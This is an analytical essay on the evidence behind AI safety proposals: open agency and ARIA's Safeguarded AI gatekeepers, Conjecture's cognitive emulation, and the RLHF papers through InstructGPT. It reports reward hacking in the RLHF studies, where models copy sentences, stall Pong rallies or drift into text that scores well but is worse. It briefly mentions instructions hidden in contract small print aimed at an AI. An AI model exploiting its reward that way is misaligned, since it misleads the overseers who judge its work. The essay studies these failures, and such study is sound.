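In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, among them davidad and Segerie, published *Roadmap for a Collaborative Prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. They admitted that OAA might slow developers down and that some would refuse to accept this. They thought they would have to demonstrate that OAA was feasible to win developers over. OAA's own designers were therefore working on the assumption that a lack of demonstrations was holding it back, but this does not show that developers would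 have responded to one.

The roadmap breaks a minimal version into nine projects. This version is meant for decisions such as how a city should spend part of its budget. Given a set of proposals X and a total budget b, an option assigns each proposal i a non-negative amount f(i), with the amounts adding up to at most b. A language model would turn a plain description of the decision into this form. In the simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down what they expect each option to do. Residents say which features, such as fairness, matter to them and how much weight each should have.

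A method called Nash bargaining then picks the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 units of money and each values an amount x at √x. If they cannot agree, a coin toss decides who gets everything, which is worth 5 to each group on average (half of √100). An even split is worth about 7.07 to each, a gain of about 2.07, and no other split gives a larger product of these gains.

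davidad had already written code for the case with two parties. He and three colleagues had also spent a few days on a way of dividing continuous quantities into a finite number of states, which some model-checking languages require, and reported promising results for problems with few dimensions. These are toy versions of single components. The roadmap left most of the work on time limits, model checking and simulation to parallel projects, so a finished minimal version might have been a good budgeting tool while lacking most of what was supposed to make OAA safe.

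No finished version seems to have followed. Kolly and Segerie had planned proof-of-concept experiments for the third quarter of 2023, industry projects by the end of that year and an international consortium by 2029. About two years after davidad's original post, one of the two reviewed progress and found the plan on track politically but not technically. The reviewer thought people at the AI Objectives Institute had tried something but knew of nothing publicly available, and called the complete lack of prototypes the main obstacle to recommending "safe by design" approaches to policymakers. This is some of the best direct evidence that OAA lost support because it lacked demonstrations, although it concerns someone who advises governments rather than a company that builds AI.

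The same reviewer had hoped for an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a video game that would run the whole scheme on a small scale. They argued that if such a game was simple, somebody should have made it by then, and if it was not, that was worth knowing. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year replied that they had no idea what such a game could be. Another reviewer wanted minimal prototypes because they expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early. According to a later comment, ARIA invited proposals for self-contained prototypes in settings such as Atari games, but its programme pages contain no results from one.

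The designers of the Gaia Network proposed it in December 2023 as a more practical route to OAA's goals that would require much less at the start. It would be a kind of web of models instead of pages. Each model would describe one thing, such as a plot of land, make predictions about it, learn from new data and share what it learned with related models. The designers dropped OAA's requirement for strict formal guarantees and expected bad models to lose influence as their predictions failed. They also acknowledged a new risk, that commercial competition within the network would push its agents towards becoming general intelligences.

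In the first half of 2023, the start-up Digital Gaia built a demonstration called Fangorn, in which each node covered one piece of land. It combined reports from farming and conservation projects in Colombia with satellite data to predict the state of the land and assess how well the projects were doing. GPT-4 helped turn experts' knowledge into the underlying model. Fangorn was a working system on a real task, which made it more mature than anything the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) had, but it was not a prototype of OAA because it had no proof checker. Its designers published no measure of its accuracy or safety with their proposal, and said that a lack of funding had kept them from making it ready for production.

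### Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 davidad added a note to his OAA post saying that his programme thesis for ARIA, a public funder, had made most of the post out of date. He had stopped using the name OAA, but still considered its successor, Safeguarded AI, to be an open agency architecture. ARIA backed the new programme with £59 million, far more than OAA had, although nobody had built even a toy version of the whole design. The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers the wider family of approaches.

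The original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA wanted at least one demonstration in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The programme had three parts, and two of them changed radically:

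| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages, software and interfaces for world models, specifications and proofs | Continuing with a wider scope; the programme ends in late 2027 |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Applications | Guaranteed AI for power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar uses | Second phase cancelled; eight cybersecurity projects funded with £22 million |

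The machine-learning part was dropped first, in late 2025, once progress in frontier models had made it look unnecessary. Applications were about to close, and davidad told ARIA he had thought the programme would probably select no team anyway. He had not realised it could be stopped until a colleague suggested it.

The applications part changed for a different reason. A safer alternative to the general chat interface does little good if anyone can use a dangerous model elsewhere, so it made most sense if developers were going to keep the most dangerous models out of open circulation. ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

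In OAA, the proof was meant to cover an AI's own conduct in the world, whereas in the revised programme it mostly covers things that AI produces. Davidad's favoured example in late 2025 was a firewall for power grids and other critical infrastructure. If the proof is sound and the specification is correct, it hardly matters whether the AI that wrote the firewall was trustworthy. This approach makes sensible use of OAA's separation between searching and checking, and it no longer needs a model of the whole world. But it offers no protection against an AI that acts outside the verified software. Verifying AI controllers for physical systems remains a longer-term aim.

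Most of the programme's output so far is foundational. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA still described this definition as a goal in the May 2026 thesis. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offered a further £14.2 million for the software and interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether each project should continue. ARIA says its teams are building and testing the toolkit, but gives no figures for how large a system the toolkit can verify or how much effort it saves. On the ladder of evidence, this is detailed specification work with some software under construction.

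The applications work is closer to practical use. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees. One of the programme's teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified where AI with such guarantees might be most useful. This work could help in building a working system, but ARIA reports no trial in which AI ran part of a supply chain under a guarantee, and no comparison with existing operations. As of early December 2026, ARIA's programme pages contain no measured safety result from any part of Safeguarded AI.

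ARIA has a strong precedent for verified software. A programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, showed that formally verified components on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. The helicopter was a working system on a real task, but it was evidence only about software that people had verified at great expense, whereas ARIA is betting that AI can make the same work cheap.

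The eight cybersecurity projects should test that bet. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals had one track for teams that build and verify components and another for teams that attack them. A good result would be a matched comparison if the attackers also tried to break ordinary software that did the same job. But it would compare verified code with unverified code, and language models might well have written both.

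## Cognitive emulation

Both versions of open agency use models that nobody understands, with safety meant to come from outside the models. Cognitive emulation (CoEm) was an attempt to rely on such models as little as possible. Its developer, Conjecture, was better placed to build something than Drexler or davidad had been. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in early 2022 with venture capital, and many of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a research collective that had trained some of the first large open-source language models.

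### Less "Magic"

In its February 2023 proposal, Conjecture said it wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A club player might attack on one side of the board because the opponent's king has few defenders there, and could explain this to a pupil. A system that reasoned this way would count as emulation, but a chess engine that picked the same move by comparing millions of positions would not.

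Conjecture wanted something people could trust because they understood it, so it proposed to emulate the steps of human thought, which would not require copying a brain. The economist Robin Hanson had popularised the word "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain. People might trust an em if they trusted the scan to have preserved the person, but its inner workings would be as opaque as those of any other brain. In Conjecture's proposal, either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step, provided that the output was what a human mind would logically produce and that nothing unexplained happened in the background without a warning label. The programming language Rust has a similar rule. It blocks unsafe uses of memory by default, and a programmer who needs one has to mark that code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

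Conjecture used the term "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and developers usually give a model new abilities by adding more of it. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted a CoEm to use it in as few places as possible and to label where and why it was used. By Conjecture's definition, much of human intuition is also Magic, which complicates the proposal.

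### Assessing a contract

Suppose a small company wants to know whether to sign a 30-page contract for leasing machinery. The simplest way to use AI is to paste the contract into a language model and ask. The output describes the terms as standard but recommends negotiating a higher limit on the supplier's liability. This may be excellent advice, but if the model failed to account for the notice period, the company can't tell from the reply. Asking for an explanation only produces more text from the same model.

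A version in the spirit of CoEm might go like this:

1. Ordinary code splits the contract into numbered clauses and lists the cross-references between them.
2. A small language model labels each clause with one of twelve types, such as payment, liability or termination.
3. Another model copies out particular facts, such as the notice period, together with the words that state them. Code checks that those words really occur in the clause.
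4. Code does the arithmetic. If the lease renews on 31 March and the notice period is 120 days, the company has to cancel by 1 December.
5. Code compares the results with rules that the company's lawyer wrote, for example that no notice period may exceed 90 days.
6. The lawyer reads the list of broken rules, along with any clause the model could not label, and decides.

Magic occurs only in steps 2 and 3. If the company misses a deadline, someone can find out whether a model copied the wrong number, the code miscounted the days or the lawyer forgot a rule, and can correct that step without changing the others. The steps also limit what a model can do. In step 2, the worst that even a very capable model can do is choose the wrong label, because the code accepts only twelve answers. A supplier who hid instructions to the AI in the small print could cause only the same error in that step.

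However, errors can build up from step to step, and the process may leave out the lawyer's most valuable skill. An experienced lawyer might feel uneasy about two clauses that are harmless separately but together let the supplier raise the rent at will. No rule in step 5 covers the combination, because nobody thought of it. A large model might well notice it in a single call. To match the lawyer, the builders would have to work out what caused the unease and write it down, or leave the judgement to a model and label it as Magic. The label is easy to add, but a process with enough Magic in it is effectively a single model call again.

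One reader, a moderately strong chess player, raised this problem with Conjecture's own example. As far as the reader knew, grandmasters do not calculate much further ahead than beginners, and most of their skill is an opaque sense of which moves and positions are good, which they cannot put into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network's evaluations of moves and positions with a search through possible moves, seemed to this reader to play much as people do. If so, a system can play chess well in the way humans do and still be full of Magic, so Conjecture's aims of humanlike reasoning and avoiding Magic conflict.

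Conjecture came to treat this as a problem to solve. In their December 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour pointed out that mathematicians pass on many proof techniques by word of mouth, but have studied a few so thoroughly that anyone can look them up. They said a major milestone for CoEm would be to distil such intuitions systematically, so that software could reuse them. That is a sensible goal, but the hardest part of emulating an expert had still not been done in late 2024.

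### Staying near human ability

Reducing the amount of Magic in a system was supposed to make its abilities predictable. Users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after OpenAI released it, and Conjecture wanted to prevent such surprises. A CoEm would stay within roughly human abilities, and its user could ensure it did not leave that range by accident.

Conjecture chose the human range because societies have long practice in managing people. An audit works partly because no clerk can forge ten thousand consistent invoices overnight. Laws and company rules rely on many such assumptions about what people can do, so an AI that stayed within those limits could fit into existing institutions. An early commenter objected that people have not learnt to build corporations whose leaders behave well, and that the leaders of AI companies were racing one another at the time. Another replied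 that corporate behaviour had improved since Victorian times, because food companies no longer routinely and knowingly poisoned their customers.

Conjecture did not present CoEm as a full solution to AI safety. People would have to supervise the system, and a careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster. Users could direct it at almost any task, just as people can devote themselves to almost any goal. Speedrunners, for instance, put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly sooner. Conjecture thought designers could largely leave out human emotions and desires. The resulting systems would help researchers solve the harder problem of making a superintelligence safe.

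Under Conjecture's litmus test, a CoEm that replaces a person should make the same kinds of mistakes as that person. Suppose a junior lawyer reads each contract and writes a report, which a senior lawyer checks. If a CoEm replaces the junior, the senior lawyer should receive the same kind of report, with the same kinds of mistakes, because the senior lawyer has learnt to check for those. A junior may skim a dull appendix but will hardly ever invent a clause, so nobody looks for invented clauses. A system that sometimes invented a clause would therefore fail the test, even if it made half as many mistakes as the junior.

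A law firm could run this test by mixing reports from junior lawyers with reports from the system, hiding the source of each, and counting the errors that the senior lawyers missed. Conjecture did not say how to carry out the test.

The test is also harder to interpret when there are many fast copies. One commenter had heard from someone at Conjecture that the system would be safe to run at human speed, and asked what use that would be when one can simply hire a person. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million days of human thinking every day. That would be useful, and Conjecture's hope of vastly accelerating safety research seems to require something like it. But no existing process has a role for such a system, so there is no person to swap it with.

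Another reader pointed out that nobody knows the limits of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic before they had positional numerals and surprisingly good afterwards, and some people may be able to talk others into almost anything. A human-level ceiling is therefore less definite than it sounds, though it is still much stricter than what other developers were proposing.

### A slower path and a secret method

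Conjecture admitted that CoEm was a slower route to artificial general intelligence than the one its rivals were taking, and illustrated the point with two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, took a great deal of bespoke human work. AlphaZero was in some sense simpler, and far stronger. The comparison may be more damaging than Conjecture intended, because it suggests that hand-built systems are weaker as well as slower to build. Similarly, one commenter said that CoEm resembled what AI researchers had tried to build, without success, before deep learning.

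The post also said that Conjecture would share few technical details for now, because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. It therefore described the properties a CoEm should have but not how to build one.

Several readers asked how Conjecture would build such systems. One wanted a concrete research path and expected the usual alignment problems to reappear in it. Another guessed that Conjecture would take existing language models apart and explain them piece by piece until less Magic remained, but doubted how far this could go. The one result of that type that this reader had studied closely gave a clear match only for a single-layer linear model, which is nothing like a language model. A third reader said the post listed desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them. A fourth said it sounded like a wish, since there would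 not be much of an alignment problem if people knew how to make humanlike systems without Magic.

Readers also doubted that CoEm could compete. One wondered whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban everything that lacked its benefits. Another thought the project would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream systems would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. This reader estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Conjecture had a handful of people and perhaps a few million. These figures are probably too high for what Conjecture planned, because the reader assumed a much closer study of the brain.

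A more hopeful reader cited the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival project started about seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. But that rival caught up by using a faster method, while Conjecture had chosen one it considered slower.

Another commenter looked at the problem from the customer's side, and thought research advances alone would not have been enough to get a CoEm released. Microsoft had just released a chatbot known as Sydney, which set off a race with Google. The commenter suggested finding out who had made that decision, who had pitched it to the executives, and what it would have taken for Microsoft to release a CoEm instead.

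None of the replies in the thread appears to be an answer from Conjecture, although one reader linked to an interview in which Leahy had said more. Within two months, readers had published at least three more posts questioning or responding to the proposal.

Conjecture later gave two rather different answers about CoEm's competitiveness. In February, Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that CoEm was the AI businesses actually wanted to buy, because they want a system that carries out instructions exactly and not "a quirky brain in a jar". That December, Leahy and Alfour wrote that their roadmap assumed the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to a separate policy plan. Both answers could be right, because reliable workflows might sell well for years without competing with the most powerful models, in which case CoEm would need that policy plan as well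 as customers.

### Was the secrecy worth it?

The argument for secrecy is a serious one, because a technique that lets AI carry out long tasks reliably is just as useful to a company that doesn't care about safety. That is probably the answer to a commenter who asked why Conjecture would not want others to have its methods if they were for controlling powerful AI. Leahy had also seen how fast ideas spread. EleutherAI, which he co-founded in July 2020, set out to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, and within a year it had released what was then the largest open-source model of that style.

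However, secrecy prevented outsiders from testing the main claim, that a system made mostly of understood steps could do valuable work and stay within human limits. They could not find mistakes in the method or build on it, and potential funders without access to the details had to take Conjecture's word.

Readers also could not tell whether the method was finished. Leahy later wrote that the first ideas for CoEm took shape in late summer 2022, that many technical questions were still open in early 2023, and that the company needed another year of incremental work to be sure of its direction. In February 2023, the company probably had less to hide and more to gain from criticism than readers might have assumed.

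Conjecture could have kept its method secret and still published results, as OpenAI did the following month when it released GPT-4's exam scores but not the model's size or training method. An outside lawyer could have compared a CoEm's reports on a few hundred contracts with GPT-4's and published the score without learning how the system worked. Competitors would have learned from a very good score that there was something worth looking for, but they would have learned much less than from the method itself, so fear of a race is a weak reason to publish no scores, even if it is a reason to withhold the method.

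### From AI macros to cognitive software

By July 2023, CoEm had come to resemble office automation. In office software, a macro is a stored sequence of actions that a user can run again. Conjecture planned libraries of "AI macros" that would each do a task at a human level, using small models trained for specific, predictable jobs. One such job could be finding the notice period in a contract clause. When the library lacked a macro, a larger system with a person in the loop would build it. Users would be able to read the whole workflow in plain language and edit it.

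Conjecture's cognitive emulation (CoEm) proposal is close to Drexler's services that build other services, but puts more emphasis on keeping every step legible. Drexler had proposed limiting what each service knows, and davidad had wanted people to understand the entire world model, so it is hard to accept as it stands Conjecture's belief that CoEm was the only architecture to bound a system's abilities and make its reasoning understandable. None of them had shown a working system that did both.

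Conjecture promised that with this design, developers would always have a clear overview of what the system could do. Once it was in use, there would be guarantees of what it would do and why, and people could intervene. The remaining danger would come from people misusing the system rather than from the system's own goals. The July account gives no test results for any of these claims.

In February 2024, Leahy made the boldest claim, that Conjecture's combinations of language models and ordinary software performed simple tasks with "perfect accuracy". The company had by then grown from 7 people to 20 and was, in his words, "all in on CoEm". Leahy wrote that it broke larger tasks into these simple ones and used new methods of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), artificial training data and supporting code to perform them. He said a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4,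 but it would do ten simple tasks in order every time, and any task it could do once it could repeat any number of times without fault.

If a building block fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a block fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs would therefore take about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, and no number of tests could show that it never fails.

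Perfect accuracy is easy to believe for step 4 of the contract example, where ordinary code counts days, but much harder to believe for step 3, where a model has to handle whatever wording a supplier's lawyers use. Doing the task once is also poor evidence that the system will work on a different contract. Leahy said that Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers, but he did not name them or give figures. Those customers may have seen better evidence than the public did.

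The December 2024 roadmap starts from software engineering. Leahy and Alfour define cognitive software as programs for jobs you could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper. They retell an anonymous account of an Oracle database whose code was supposedly so tangled that programmers ran millions of tests after changing one line. They consider AI development worse, because Oracle can at least test each small part of its code separately, and nobody can do that with the inside of a neural network. This is a strong argument for building from components, and it does not depend on the components thinking like people.

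Several of the roadmap's five phases were under way at once. Leahy and Alfour put Tactics first because clumsy tools had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had.

In the second phase, Conjecture would develop its own programming language, CTAC (Cognitive TACtics), inspired by Ltac, a language for guiding a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac has a command that tries a step and, if it fails, restores the previous state. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for language models, including one that would review a program's recent actions and, if something seemed wrong, pause it until a person had checked. Users could already try CTAC, but its creators called it an "early proof of concept" and far from complete.

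The third phase aimed to add many abilities while keeping them well organised. The roadmap's example is Voyager, a system by other researchers in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs called skills. Later skills can reuse earlier ones, so the system learns to do more while the model stays the same, and people can read everything it has learnt. Some skills were sensible, such as one for making a chest, but others, such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", were narrow and badly organised. Leahy and Alfour concluded that such a system needs careful engineering and human review, either before a program runs, while it is running or afterwards from a record of what it did.

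Voyager is the best evidence in the roadmap because it was a working system whose abilities grew in a readable form, but it supports only part of the case for CoEm. GPT-4 still did the reasoning, and people can read the skills to see what the system does in the game, but not why the model wrote them. The "V2" skills also show that readable parts can combine into something people find hard to follow.

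In the fourth phase, Conjecture would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it learned from each, and undo the change if necessary. A model that learns to program, for example, should not also pick up human psychology from the comments in code. The company could not afford to train a suitable model from scratch, so it was trying to predict what existing models would learn from fine-tuning. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and thought they knew how to solve the problem fully, but included no results.

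CoEm itself was the fifth phase. Leahy and Alfour said their many thoughts on what human cognition is and how to achieve it would "have to wait for another day". Nearly two years after the original proposal, they had still not published its central part.

### What Conjecture delivered

None of Conjecture's four main accounts of CoEm, from February 2023 to December 2024, contains a benchmark score or a comparison with a language model. The product had some of the promised features:

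| What Conjecture promised in July 2023 | Position in the December 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Workflows that users can read and edit | Present in Tactics, as short programs |
| An opportunity to intervene | A design aim for later phases, not among the listed features of Tactics |
| Models trained for specific tasks | Internal research; Tactics connects users to outside model providers |
| A clear overview of the system's abilities | A research goal, with no published method |
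| Guarantees of what the system will do and why | None described |

Workflows written in Tactics are readable, so a company could build the contract process in it and have its lawyer inspect every rule. But a programmer could write the same steps in any common language. The benefit comes from dividing up the task, which Tactics mainly makes more convenient. Tactics lacks the features that were supposed to keep a CoEm within human limits.

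The public examples were also modest. In December 2024, Conjecture published instructions for using Tactics to make a simple text game and a copy of Infinite Craft, a browser game in which players combine words to create new ones. These are good introductions to a programming tool, but they could not have shown whether an AI can replace a person in a job, because neither example attempts it.

CoEm remained a written argument with a partial specification, and the company's working product did not test that argument. A company with paying customers and several years of work might have been expected to produce stronger evidence. Secrecy explains only some of the gap. It can explain why methods went unpublished, and perhaps why nobody outside heard about successful tests, but not why the roadmap described CoEm as the most distant and speculative stage.

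In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. The roadmap had assumed that governments would stop developers from going straight for superintelligence, and ControlAI campaigns for them to do so.

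## How reinforcement learning from human feedback was shown to work

RLHF had measured results from the start, which none of the architecture proposals had. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at first with colleagues at DeepMind, extended it from simulated robots to a language model that customers were using. Four papers record most of that progress, and the early results were weaker than the method's later success might suggest.

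### Comparisons, scores and a penalty

For many tasks, people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one. For example, if someone asks why bread rises, a language model that has only learned to predict text might explain yeast, or it might continue with more questions about baking, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Almost anyone can tell which reply is better, but no simple program can measure this.

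To use human judgements in training, researchers first have the model write two or more replies to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the best. They ask for comparisons because people are more consistent when choosing between two replies than when deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7.

The researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and produces a single number, r. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

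P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the explanation of yeast scores 1.5 and the list of questions 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, that a person picks the explanation. The reward model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picked the explanation, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picked the list, the loss is about 1.31, and training corrects the scores more strongly.

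The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points. If 73 people in 100 prefer the explanation, the best-fitting gap is again 1, whether the other 27 were careless or had a different idea of a good reply.

In the last step, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read these replies, which makes the method affordable. But the reward model has learned only from the kinds of reply that people compared, and it may give high scores to very strange ones. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

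reward = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made the yeast explanation 20 times as likely as it was and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which reduces the score from 1.5 to about 1.2.

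Unlimited training would multiply each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Two replies that start out equally likely and score 1.5 and 0.5 would end up at odds of 2.7 to 1 if β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 if β is 0.1. With a small β, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the reward model is right.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

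*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the basic method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a score, which the researchers hid from the learning program. They gave the program human comparisons instead and used the score to measure how well it had learned.

Contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task made most of the comparisons. They watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 comparisons per robot task, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true score.

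The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of program trained on the true score. Overtaking is hard to discover by trial and error, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards it.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This was probably the most persuasive result, because human feedback is unnecessary in games that already have a score.

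The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, with people judging less than 1% of what the program did. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, because labour already cost about as much as computing.

When people supplied all their comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what the score measured, and similar problems appeared later. Collecting new comparisons during training helped, because people could then object to the program's new behavior.

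This counts as a toy system, but it was measured much better than most toy systems. The true score made it possible to measure how much performance the program lost by learning from people, although each result with real human feedback came from a single run.

### GPT-2 learns to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness.

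Summarizing text was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers found that these figures were misleading because the model was mostly copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences.

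Copying was partly sensible, because Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries themselves, they judged 26 accurate, compared with 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But copied sentences are also quick to check, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were mostly just checking for copying. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

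The experiments also showed why the penalty for drifting from the original model matters. Without it, the model trained to sound cheerful produced strings of disconnected words that scored well. In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but training now favoured text that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

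The system worked on a real task, but only barely, since copying three sentences from the source text produced a better summary. This paper alone would have given a company little reason to choose RLHF. OpenAI's researchers blamed the quality of their data and tried again.

### Better summaries from a smaller model

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models. They also supervised the labellers much more closely, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their choices throughout. Labellers had often disagreed with the researchers in the 2019 experiment, but now agreed with them 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

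The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times as large that had learned only by imitating the users' summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, which suggested that the method would work better with larger models.

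Some of the improvement came from the new models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Adjusting for length reduced their advantage over the human summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger model still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

The most important experiment for safety tested what happens when training optimizes too strongly for the reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the original model, and asked labellers to judge the summaries they produced. At first the summaries improved, but then they got worse even as the reward model scored them higher. The reward model was still accurate for the sort of summary people had compared, but training had led the models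 to produce other sorts.

Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

This was close to a matched comparison on a real task, and the two model sizes gave a first hint of a trend. But the budgets were unequal. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the human comparisons took thousands of hours of labour. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked the resources to put the same effort into high-quality summaries for the rival model to imitate. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore have come from the extra careful human work, whatever form it took.

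### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, using prompts that covered almost anything a customer might ask. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each of many other prompts. Ranking saved effort, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons. These rankings were used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model produced InstructGPT.

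Labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when the prompt includes examples of what the user wants, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given such examples.

The extra training was cheap beside the original training. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second for a day:

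| Stage of training for the largest model | Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' replies | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, in the final version | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures leave out the contractors' wages and the failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues reported that the total, including data collection and experimental runs, was still a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, more of this training was then a better investment than a larger model.

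InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an alignment tax and warned, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training back into the reinforcement learning. The model then overtook GPT-3 on one test but still lagged on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

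The team also tried to rule out simpler explanations. New labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. To test whether other instruction training would work as well, the researchers trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. InstructGPT also beat a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' replies about 73% of the time, so training on comparisons improved on imitation alone.

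This paper reached the top two grades of evidence. It compared models on the same prompts with the same measure, and labellers preferred InstructGPT at all three sizes tested, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The budgets again differed in human labour, but the 1.3-billion-parameter result makes computing power an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

### Why this evidence was easy to act on

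InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and started from its trained weights, so any difference between their replies had to come from the additional training. Open agency has no such natural baseline, because its planners, critics and auditors all change at once, and a tester has to decide how much human help to allow each system being compared.

The researchers also measured something customers would notice, since a reader can easily see that one reply explains yeast while the other asks four more questions about baking. If a company makes plans easier to audit, users may notice nothing until something goes wrong.

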